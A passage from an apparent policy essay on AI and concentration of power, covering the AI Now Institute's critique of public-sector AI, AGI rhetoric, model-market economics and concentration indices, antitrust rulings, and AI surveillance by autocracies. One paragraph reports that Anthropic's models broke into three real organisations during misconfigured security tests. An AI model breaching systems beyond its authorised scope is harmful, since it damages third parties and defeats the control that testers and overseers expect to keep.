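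It is also hard to know what to compare the systems with. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect have used a predictive score since 2016. Brennan and colleagues note that callers report black and biracial families three and a half times as often as white families, and that the score draws on how often people call. The figure describes the callers, so it doesn't show whether the score makes the disparity worse than it would be if staff relied on their own judgement.

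Brennan and colleagues assume that the old cases predict the new ones. They say that AI tools have not become more capable since Michigan built its system, and that foundation models may be worse. This was hard to defend in 2025. The way agencies buy and use these systems may well carry over. That is a good reason to study the old cases, but we can learn little from them about how often a 2026 model would make the same mistake.

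Finally, they name no large technology company in the Michigan, Dutch or Allegheny cases. They answer this objection in general terms, saying that smaller suppliers often run on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud and find it hard to leave. This explains how Big Tech profits from government contracts, but not the false accusations, which Michigan could have made just as easily on its own computers.

### New York's chatbot and DOGE

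In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot built on Microsoft's Azure AI for its MyCity portal. The chatbot told one resident that an employer could legally fire someone for complaining of sexual harassment, which is false. When the city asked what data the chatbot was trained on, Microsoft replied that this was proprietary. At a public hearing, a council member asked who was responsible for judging whether the chatbot worked, and the city's technology office said the vendor was. By 2025 the city had spent more than $100 million on private contracts for MyCity.

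That exchange is more revealing than the chatbot's mistake, which an engineer might fix in a week. The city had bought a public service it couldn't inspect and left the supplier to evaluate it. On this account, MyCity fails Lazar's test of how power should be exercised. Brennan and colleagues go further and suggest that the project's purpose may have been to centralise data about citizens and enrich contractors. They give little evidence of intent, and an ordinary procurement failure would explain the same facts.

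Brennan and colleagues likewise call the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) a power grab and treat efficiency as the pretext. Elon Musk led this cost-cutting operation at the start of President Trump's second term. Its officials said AI could find savings, detect fraud, automate government tasks and determine which employees were essential. DOGE staff gained access to people's tax data, credit histories and social security payments across federal agencies. Brennan and colleagues point out that DOGE closed offices that were modernising government technology, cut agencies with tiny budgets, and left Musk's own federal contracts alone.

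They also say that it doesn't matter whether DOGE used AI. This is reasonable for their argument, since a promise of automation can justify a transfer of control even if the software never arrives. But it limits what the case can prove about AI. After DOGE cut 12 per cent of the Social Security Administration's staff, callers waited more than four hours on hold, and the cuts alone could explain the wait.

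DOGE fits the Big Tech argument less well than MyCity does. Technology companies hoped to gain from it, and the chief executive of the software company Workday called it a "tremendous opportunity". But a small team inside the government, working for the president and a businessman with his own interests, gained control of the data. That is closer to what the democracy and AI safety communities fear.

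The AI Now Institute's work in 2026 applies the same argument to new areas. Its *Research* page lists a larger health care programme from May and *Double Agents*, a July study which argues that AI agents meant to defend computer systems increase cyber risks. In June, the institute's Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari began a series on how Europe's AI market is entangled with American companies. In November, the institute announced a guest report by Maroussia Lévesque on the corporate structure of AI companies and their accountability to their stated missions.

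### The claim that AGI talk serves the industry

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Brennan and colleagues call it "the argument to end all other arguments", because if AGI is about to arrive, investors should keep paying for data centres and governments can put off dealing with the systems already in use. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people won't solve climate change by themselves and AGI might. They say nurses and teachers also lose influence, because software engineers become the experts on everyone's work.

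The vagueness of the term "AGI" helps the companies. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft counted AGI as achieved when AI could generate $100 billion in profits. Brennan and colleagues also cite a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Their historical parallel is the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion on ambitious promises about machine intelligence and did not meet its own goals.

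Critics also object to AI companies' warnings of catastrophe. They argue that a company that says its product could end the world is also claiming that the product is extremely powerful and that a rival country must not get it first. They add that such warnings draw attention away from present harms, a separate claim that experiments can test. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the announcement "a marketing post". According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, in November she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommended established risk assessment methods.

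The companies' own lobbying papers are the best evidence that they use forecasts about future AI to argue for policies they want now. Google's proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan opened with AI's potential to revolutionise health care, then asked the federal government to override state AI laws. Anthropic's proposals cited its chief executive's prediction that AI would eliminate most cancers, in support of more energy for data centres and faster government adoption of AI.

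But a forecast can be right even if it benefits whoever makes it. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, and we find out whether it does by testing the drug. The survey also asked only about scaling up existing approaches, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI soon by some other method.

Brennan and colleagues report that large parts of the industry fought hard against California's SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI companies to document and review their most advanced models. This counts against the charge that talk of catastrophe simply serves the industry, because companies would then have had less reason to resist a law based on such talk. Brennan and colleagues would say that companies like such talk as long as it leads to voluntary standards that they help to write. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim, and it allows that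 some people sincerely fear catastrophe and want binding rules.

### The 2025 claims about failure and profit

In June 2025 Brennan and colleagues claimed that AI systems often fail at basic tasks in real settings, and that AI had no profitable uses and none on the horizon. Both are factual claims that we can now check.

Brennan and colleagues named FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as an example of a poor test of ability because its questions have clear, fixed answers. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on its hardest tier. The best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, on an earlier version of the problem set. The objection to such tests still has some force. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research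 questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Security incidents also make it hard to describe these systems as shallow, since a system that can break into an organisation is no longer failing at basic tasks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute argued in October that the companies are responsible for failing to follow standard security practice. He may well be right, but the breaches are still evidence of what the models can do.

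The claim that AI lacks a consistent revenue stream has held up less well. Brennan and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. Mother Jones' *Geek tragedy* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported revenue for 2025 at $20 billion. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for its September 2026 figure, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026) relies on a single source. Both figures are unaudited run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. They could be wrong by a wide margin and still contradict the claim.

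They don't show a profit, however. OpenAI has said it plans to invest $1.4 trillion in infrastructure over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, two and a half times the revenue Axios reported. The gains to customers are unclear as well. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as a year before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

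If the investment fails, the public may bear part of the loss. Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke in October 2026 of a "slow bailout" of AI companies. Indiana, for example, exempts data centres from sales tax on equipment and energy for up to 50 years. Mother Jones estimates that the exemption could save Amazon $4 billion on its data centre in New Carlisle. Brennan and colleagues quote a Microsoft executive who couldn't think of any site his company had chosen because of tax incentives. If that is typical, states are giving up tax revenue for nothing, though one executive's recollection isn't enough to show that it is.

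### What remains if the systems work well

Brennan and colleagues say that their argument holds whether or not the technology works. Much of the argument does, and some of their most persuasive cases involve systems that did exactly what the buyer wanted. Amazon tracks its warehouse workers by the minute and can fire someone who accumulates 30 minutes of "time off task" on three separate days in a year. A 2024 Senate investigation found that its warehouse workers were almost twice as likely to be injured as those in other warehouses. RealPage makes software that collects confidential data on rents and recommends what landlords should charge. More than three million rental units use the technology, and the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company in 2024. Better software would let Amazon measure its workers more closely and let landlords set higher rents.

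Dependence on a few suppliers would also grow if the systems worked well. A city would find it harder to give up a chatbot that handled most of its correspondence correctly than one that gave bad legal advice. Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that AI agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. This risk also depends on the systems working, since people are unlikely to hand their shopping and correspondence to agents that don't.

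The arguments that depend on AI failing would no longer hold. If an automated benefits system made fewer errors than caseworkers, applicants would have a reason to want it, provided they could still appeal. If services improved, it would also be harder to call automation an excuse for cuts. The claim that scale was merely a choice that suited Big Tech would look weaker, because scale would have delivered much of what its supporters promised.

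Whether ordinary people gained would then depend on their bargaining power. Brennan and colleagues give the example of American factories around the Second World War, where wages rose even as machine tools became more automated. They credit strong unions and federal policy, and say workers lost ground after both weakened in the 1980s. This is only one example, and other things changed in those decades, but it is stronger support for their advice to organise workers than for their proposal for innovation without AI at the centre. If AI works, a country that follows that proposal gives up real benefits, and the proposal's supporters would have to argue that independence from a few companies is worth the loss.

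## Market data, economics and court cases on AI monopoly

Competition scholars ask a narrower question than the AI Now Institute does. They ask whether any company in the AI supply chain can charge too much, sell worse products or shut out rivals without losing its customers. To answer this, they study prices, market shares, production costs and court records. This evidence is more systematic than a collection of failures in welfare offices, but using it requires first deciding what counts as harm and where one market ends and another begins. Economists, judges and officials disagree about both.

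### Two standards for judging a monopoly

American courts have mostly followed the consumer-welfare standard since the late 1970s. The lawyer Robert Bork made the case for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). Under this standard, a merger or business practice is illegal only if it leaves consumers worse off, usually through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. A firm that grew large by charging less than its rivals has done nothing wrong under this standard. The standard appeals to judges because economists can help them apply it.

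Lina Khan wrote *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) as a law student. She criticized the consumer welfare standard, which judges harm to competition mainly by its effect on consumer prices. Amazon had grown for two decades on low prices and thin profits. Khan argued that selling below cost was a rational way to take over a market, because investors rewarded growth more than profit. Amazon also ran the marketplace and warehouses that competing sellers needed. Neither practice raises the price of a book today. Khan proposed either returning to stricter antitrust rules or regulating dominant platforms like utilities. She chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to January 2025.

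Columbia law professor Tim Wu made the political part of the neo-Brandeisian argument in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018). Even in an industry whose prices are falling, three firms can agree on what they want from a government much more easily than three hundred can, and each gets a larger share of whatever their lobbying wins.

Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard reply that it already counts worse quality and slower innovation as harm, so a good lawyer can bring many of Khan's cases under it. They also fear that a law against "power" would let officials pursue companies they dislike. Antitrust officials have less reason to look beyond consumers if other laws, such as those on lobbying and campaign finance, can contain corporate political power by themselves.

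### AI as infrastructure

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman, extends the neo-Brandeisian argument to AI. It compares chips, cloud computing and foundation models to railways, telephone networks and power grids. All of these are expensive to build, and many other businesses depend on them. The United States has long regulated such industries under special rules, which the professors call the law of networks, platforms and utilities.

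A company in this position can hurt its customers in ways that have little to do with price. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 reports that Nvidia avoided giving large allocations of scarce chips to companies trying to compete with it. Several software firms complained that Amazon's cloud business had copied their products. If investors expect a cloud company to copy whatever succeeds in a field, they may stop funding start-ups in that field, which venture capitalists call a "kill zone".

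Narechania and Sitaraman argue that ordinary antitrust cases come too late to prevent this, and the US Supreme Court has made them hard to win. Since 1993, a plaintiff who complains of prices below cost has also had to show that the defendant could later recoup its losses. In 2009 the Court rejected a claim by internet providers that AT&T charged them so much for access to its network that they could not match its retail prices. A model developer with the same complaint about its cloud supplier might well lose too.

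Narechania and Sitaraman would therefore set rules in advance. The strictest is structural separation, which keeps the owner of an essential service out of the businesses that depend on it. A 1906 law, for example, barred American railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake. Under such a rule, Amazon, Microsoft and Google could sell computing power but could not also develop AI models or applications. Narechania and Sitaraman are less sure about separating chips from clouds, because designing the two together may bring technical benefits. Structural separation is blunt, but a regulator can easily tell whether a company is in a forbidden business.

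Non-discrimination rules would let a cloud company keep its own models as long as it served rival developers on the same published terms. These rules are harder to enforce than separation, because the regulator has to compare how the company treats different customers, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they need. But separation alone isn't enough, since a cloud company with no models of its own could still overcharge or refuse particular developers. Narechania and Sitaraman see the two rules as complements.

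Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch providers. American telephone companies had to let departing customers keep their numbers, and a common programming interface would similarly let a developer move an application from an OpenAI model to a Google one. A public option is a service that the state provides alongside private ones, such as a public cloud for researchers and start-ups. It would do little for competition if the government rented the capacity from the large cloud companies, because the payments would strengthen the companies that the public option is meant to compete with.

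Narechania and Sitaraman saw no reason to wait, because they thought the structure of the industry was already stable. That view has held up well for chips and cloud computing but less well for models. They expected that many fields would have only one or a few foundation models for each type of application, but the OECD now counts dozens of language model developers.

### Why models may still tend towards monopoly

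A market with many competitors can end up with few if large producers have lower costs than small ones. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) think large producers of foundation models have this advantage. They divide the cost of a model into three parts: a large fixed cost for training it, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer it produces. They cite an estimate that the computing power Google used to train Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million.

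Excluding adaptation, the average cost of a unit of output is F/q + c, where F is the cost of training, q is the number of units sold, and c is the cost of producing one more. Suppose a unit is 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure text), F is $130 million, and c is $1, roughly OpenAI's cost in late 2024. A developer that sells 130 million units must charge $2 for each to break even, while one that sells ten times as many needs only $1.10. The larger developer could charge $1.50 and make a good profit, but the smaller one would lose money if it matched that price.

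Foundation models have economies of scale. They also have economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, plan a holiday and find errors in code. Its developer can therefore spread the cost of training over many industries, which a specialist developer cannot do. Spending on computing power to train the leading models roughly tripled every year over 15 years. Korinek and Vipra calculate that if this trend continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar model by the end of the decade, though they point out that no industry can outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

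Feedback from users could widen a leading developer's advantage. As Narechania and Sitaraman describe it, the developer of a popular application collects more recent and more relevant data than its rivals, trains on it, and attracts still more users with the improved product. The strength of this effect depends on how much the data improves the model. Developers increasingly train on data that other models generate, which Korinek and Vipra describe as replacing data with computing power. This makes it easier to catch up with a firm that has more users, unless that firm also has more chips.

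The last force is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers of the supply chain. Model developers have growing reasons to join with suppliers of chips and data and with sellers of consumer products, according to Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of an earlier draft by Korinek and Vipra. They can do so without a merger. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* treats capital as a separate layer, which makes sense because suppliers in this industry finance their customers. In October 2024, OpenAI insisted that its new investors, who included Nvidia, not invest in rival companies. Earlier that year, Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, which antitrust authorities suspected was a disguised takeover.

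Korinek and Vipra also consider what would happen if developers built AI that could do all human cognitive work. The market for models would then be the entire economy, and its few suppliers would have power far beyond economics. Competition policy would check that power as well as prices. They call this scenario speculative, but the AI safety community shares the worry, and Vipra held a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of that community's research groups.

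### Evidence of competition

Korinek and Vipra also provide some of the best evidence against an AI monopoly. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In head-to-head comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after he founded it. OpenAI had also cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

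When products are such close substitutes, rivals undercut one another until the price barely covers c, the cost of one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It is good for customers but can't last when fixed costs are high, because a developer that charges only c never recovers its fixed costs, F. Eventually some developers must leave the market, find another source of income or raise their prices. Low prices in 2024 or 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what prices will be after investors stop covering the losses. Khan made the same point about Amazon.

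The OECD's findings for 2026 are similarly mixed. It calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", although it has recorded short-lived leads and a steep fall in prices. Its price index tracks the price of a token, but AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more tokens than chatbots, so the cost of a finished task may rise even if token prices fall. The OECD also worries that developers may offer their most capable models only to selected customers, which would favour companies already large in cloud computing, security or finance. It advises governments to monitor these markets closely, because acting early may hamper innovation and acting late may leave a few firms entrenched.

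Customers do switch suppliers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimate that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 per cent. They also find that start-ups took 63 per cent of revenue from AI applications, up from 36 per cent a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a kill zone, at least so far. These figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and several of the start-ups.

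Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading developers can charge. Korinek and Vipra describe Meta's decision to give away its Llama models as competition pushing the price to zero. But Tully and colleagues report that open models' share of business use fell from 19 to 11 per cent in a year, and that Chinese models had only 1 per cent. A free alternative can hold prices down even if few customers choose it, provided it is good enough for them to switch to.

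Andrew Ferguson, who succeeded Khan as chairman of the FTC, thinks the danger lies further up the supply chain. Casper (2026), in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, reports that in August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", citing almost weekly releases. He was more worried about chips, power and construction, where existing monopolies could squeeze AI developers or a company could buy control of a chokepoint. Asked whether four or five large developers were enough, he gave no number but said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

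Ferguson's observation appears to contradict Korinek and Vipra, who report rapidly rising costs. Both can be right, because copying last year's best model gets cheaper while building next year's gets more expensive. His observation is reassuring about ordinary business software, where last year's model is often good enough, but less so for anyone who fears what the owner of the most capable model could do.

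### How concentrated is the market for models?

Competition authorities usually calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding up the results, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among a hundred firms scores 100. (Dividing by 10,000 gives the 0-to-1 version mentioned earlier.) The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

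Tully and colleagues give Anthropic 40 per cent of business use of language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent, or 88 per cent together. The calculation is:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The other 12 per cent would add at most 144 points, if a single firm held all of it, so the index is between 2,770 and 2,914. A market split equally among three or four firms would have a similar index. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If Google bought a developer with 3 per cent of the market, that would add 2 × 21 × 3, or 126 points. Under the guidelines, a merger in a market this concentrated is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points.

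The shares are estimates. Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025, weighted the answers by the size of each application, and compared the results with published accounts where they could. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI first, with about 56 per cent of spending. The venture capital firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, so each investor found that a company it part-owns leads the market. The surveys could differ without either being dishonest, because a16z asked chief information officers at large companies, while Tully and colleagues also counted applications built by start-ups.

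Other sources measure something else again. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) gives OpenAI 55.3 per cent and Anthropic only 7.3 per cent. Langfuse makes software for developers of AI applications, and its figures probably reflect the habits of its own users. Menlo Ventures published an earlier set of shares in mid-2025, with Anthropic at 32 per cent. Korinek and Vipra report shares of all spending on generative AI in 2023, with OpenAI at 39 per cent and Microsoft at 30. The lowest possible index for each market follows from the published shares:

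| Market | Date | Largest shares (%) | Index, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business use of models (Menlo Ventures) | Mid-2025 | 32, 25, 20, 9, 1 | 2,131 |
| Business use of models (Tully and colleagues) | Late 2025 | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770 |
| Models for coding only (Tully and colleagues) | Late 2025 | 54, 21 | 3,357 |
| Large companies' spending on models (a16z) | About the end of 2025 | 56 | 3,136 |
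| Model use (Langfuse) | September 2025 | 55.3, 13.1, 7.3 | 3,283 |
| Generative AI, Microsoft and OpenAI as two firms (Korinek and Vipra) | End of 2023 | 39, 30, 7 | 2,470 |
| Generative AI, Microsoft and OpenAI as one firm (Korinek and Vipra) | End of 2023 | 69, 7 | 4,810 |

All of these results are above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, so the market for models is highly concentrated whichever source is used. The exact value of the index depends heavily on choices that the data can't settle. For example, Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models in 2023, and counting the two companies as one for that reason nearly doubles the index.

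Measured concentration is much lower if the market is defined more broadly. Tully and colleagues estimate that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $12.5 billion on direct access to models. The three leaders' sales of model access make up about 14, 9 and 7 per cent of the $37 billion, and add only about 316 points to the concentration index. The true figure would be higher because these companies also sell applications, but the market might no longer count as highly concentrated.

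Antitrust economists define a market by asking what customers would do if the price rose slightly and stayed there. A shop that needs a simple chatbot could move to a free model, but a software company that relies on the best coding agent may have only two or three options. There may therefore be no single market for models, and a developer could face strong competition for one group of customers and very little for another. Even in a correctly defined market, as *Artificial Intelligence* notes, efficient firms may have won a high share by being better.

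The index also does not measure turnover among the leading companies. The 2023 shares that Tully and colleagues report give an index of at least 2,693, close to its level in late 2025. Between those dates, OpenAI lost nearly half its share and another company took the lead. An economist who fears entrenched monopoly would find that encouraging, but someone who thinks three companies are too few to control such a technology would see no improvement.

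### What authorities and courts have done

In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later, in the last days of Khan's term, that the cloud companies had gained financial stakes, rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a right to be consulted. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. FTC staff warned that these terms could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, and could give the cloud companies confidential information about AI models. The staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

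Korinek and Vipra summarise three main risks that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified in 2024. Firms might restrict access to critical inputs, use their power over consumers or businesses to distort the market for models, or extend their dominance through partnerships. Yet the CMA reviewed five deals between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024 and 2025 and blocked none. It concluded that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not acquired control, so merger law did not apply. The CMA has gone further in related markets. In 2025 its inquiry found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud computing, and it gave Google's search business a special status that lets the regulator impose rules on Google, including on AI answers in search results.

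The most important US ruling for AI so far came in the Google search case. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta rejected the Department of Justice's request to make Google sell Chrome. But he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine, browser or Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies. He said generative AI had changed the case because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. The ruling addresses two of the advantages that Narechania and Sitaraman identify, data and distribution, but it still lets Google pay phone makers to feature its products. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

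The FTC lost its case against Meta two months later. It had sued in 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that Meta monopolised "personal social networking", a market in which its main rival was Snapchat. Judge James Boasberg found that people now used Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos, as they did TikTok and YouTube. The FTC had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and Meta had none in this wider market. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Critics of antitrust can say that competition arrived without court intervention. Narechania and Sitaraman could reply that a remedy is useless in a fast-moving market if the case takes five years to reach judgment. An authority that sued an AI developer today would have to define a market that still made sense in 2031.

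Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, shows the limits of market shares as a guide to mergers. Nvidia confirmed the deal in September, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia sells chips and Hugging Face hosts models, so the deal adds little or nothing to the concentration index in either market. The risk is that Nvidia could make the site work better with its own chips than with a rival's. Its promise to keep the site open may be sincere, but customers would be safer with a non-discrimination rule, which would still bind Nvidia if its interests changed. The purchase also looks like the kind of upstream deal that Ferguson had warned against two weeks earlier.

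SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought Cursor, a popular coding tool. Tully and colleagues had used Cursor as their example of how a start-up could beat Microsoft, because it let programmers choose among models from different developers and adopt a better one on the day it came out. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date. Cursor's customers would then have fewer models to choose from. A rule that applied only to SpaceX would not have prevented this, because OpenAI, a competitor of SpaceX, is the company withdrawing access.

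### Power without high prices

Market data record what companies sell, but companies can also gain political power in other ways. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that large firms lobby on taxes and labour law as well as on rules for their own industry. They cite research which found that when rich Americans and the majority want different policies, the rich usually get their way. Other political scientists dispute how often the two groups disagree. If only a few models answer most people's questions, the owners of those models can also influence which subjects people hear about. A price cut may increase this influence by bringing in more users.

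Testing these claims requires other evidence, such as how often officials rewrite a rule after a company objects, or how long a ministry would take to replace its supplier. Market data can help with the second question, since economists know how to measure switching costs, but is of little use for the first. A government could have five cheap, competing AI suppliers and still give way whenever all five wanted the same thing.

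Market shares also leave out models that a company doesn't sell. If a developer kept its most capable model for its own staff, the model would not add to the developer's market share or change the index. The OECD's concern about selective access partly covers this, but only as a problem for rival businesses. The AI safety community worries about what the people with access could do to everyone else, which could happen even with fierce competition among the models on sale.

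## Country comparisons and surveillance studies on AI and autocracy

Democracy and human-rights groups worry that falling AI prices make it easier for governments to monitor and censor their citizens. A government that wanted to watch its citizens once had to pay people to follow suspects, read letters and recruit informers, so it could watch only some of them. Facial recognition and language models do part of that work at much lower cost. They can also produce propaganda in bulk and find forbidden posts for censors to delete. Governments that can't build these tools can buy them, sometimes from companies in autocracies.

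*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a Quartz article by Stephen Kafeero about how the Ugandan government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei against dissent after anti-government protests. Officials were also exploring links with the tax and immigration authorities. Local organisations called for a ban, with little or no effect.

The Ugandan case shows that a government used the technology, but not how much difference it made, because the police were arresting protesters long before they had it. To measure that difference, researchers have to compare many countries, or many places within one country.

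### Chinese exports or any government's police

Some warnings about digital authoritarianism are mainly geopolitical and describe democracies as competing with autocracies, especially China, over whose technology the world will use. In *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025), for example, Valentin Weber warns that China's progress in AI surveillance and other new technologies could spread repression to other countries. The National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation funded by the US Congress, published the report. Weber relies more on informed judgement than on measured effects because some of the technologies are still in development. People who share his concern usually want democracies to restrict trade in surveillance tools, help other countries find alternatives to Chinese suppliers, and in some cases limit China's access to advanced chips.

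Human-rights groups worry about any government that can watch people without effective limits. Amnesty International launched its Ban the Scan campaign against facial recognition in 2021, starting with its use by the New York police. In 2019, Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained Uighurs on a huge scale, to find out which behaviour it treated as suspicious. Human-rights groups want bans or strict limits on what the police can do, and legal duties for the companies that supply them, wherever those companies are based.

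The surveillance in Xinjiang is wrong under both arguments, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about an American company that sells cameras to American police. Someone concerned mainly with China may see the company as an asset, because a strong American industry gives other countries an alternative to Huawei. A human-rights group would ask who can search the footage and whether they need a judge's approval.

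### What country scores can show

Freedom House's 21 questions cover access to the internet, censorship and violations of users' rights. Analysts propose a score for each country, and staff and outside experts review it. In the 2023 edition, Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz and Kian Vesteinsson found that people had used generative AI to distort political or social debate in at least 16 countries. They also found that laws in at least 21 countries required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. These figures show how widespread the practices were, but not how much they affected public debate.

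Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) reports that, over 15 years, scores fell most consistently on the question of whether governments or other powerful actors manipulate online information. Besides using AI-generated content, these actors pay commenters to pose as ordinary users, imitate trusted news sites and recruit influencers. Much of the decline happened before generative AI was widely available, so AI can't be the main explanation for the whole trend.

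The annual totals have the same limitation. Freedom House's *Persistent Authoritarian Repression and Backsliding in Democracies Drive 15th Consecutive Year* (2025) reported that conditions had deteriorated in 27 countries and improved in 17. In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson found improvements in 8 countries and declines in twice as many. The largest decline was in Iran, where the authorities killed thousands of protesters and later cut most people off from the internet for about 88 days, neither of which requires AI. The Standard's *AI accelerates internet freedom decline, report finds*, which covered the 2023 edition, also attributed the decline partly to more traditional means of repression.

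The 2026 edition focuses more on laws that could extend surveillance or censorship in the name of protection. Since February 2026, India has required platforms to label AI-generated content, but the same rules cut the time they have to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. Several countries now require social media companies to check users' ages, which some companies do by analysing a photo of the user's face. A bill in Turkey would run these checks through a government identity system, tying every account to a real name. Freedom House was already concerned with government control of technology companies before the AI boom. The 2021 edition was called "The Global Drive to Control Big Tech", as Iyer and Hendrix (2025) recall in *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*.

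V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, covers nearly every country and asks several experts about each. A statistical model adjusts for experts who score more strictly than others. V-Dem's 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in about two decades that autocracies had been in the majority. The count doesn't measure AI, but V-Dem also asks experts about online censorship and surveillance. Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright used this kind of data in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020) and found that dictatorships with more digital repression faced a lower risk of protest. These dictatorships also tended to use more violence, which suggests that digital tools supplement torture and killing more than they replace them.

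Scores like these depend partly on expert judgement. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, and that experts might have become more pessimistic. Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that such indicators miss a lot, because a ruler can hold regular elections and still silence the press. They also found little evidence that experts had become harsher over time. In Freedom House's case, many of the events behind the scores, such as government internet shutdowns, are also easy to verify, even if people disagree about how many points to deduct for them.

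### Counting countries that use AI surveillance

Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a more direct measure. Feldstein looked for public evidence that governments used facial recognition, AI-assisted policing or "smart city" systems that combine cameras and other sensors. He found it in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. AI surveillance was used by 51 per cent of advanced democracies and 37 per cent of closed autocracies, which have no meaningful elections.

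This last result may be partly because rich countries can afford more equipment and journalists in democracies are freer to report on it. The index also doesn't separate lawful use from abuse, so an airport passport gate and a system for tracking dissidents both count. Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and he described the results as a snapshot. They show where governments have adopted the technology, but not whether it works or reduces protest.

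### Protests and facial recognition in China

The best evidence of an effect comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether protests lead local police to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases reduce later unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and matched them with government contracts by prefecture (an administrative area below the province). In one 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

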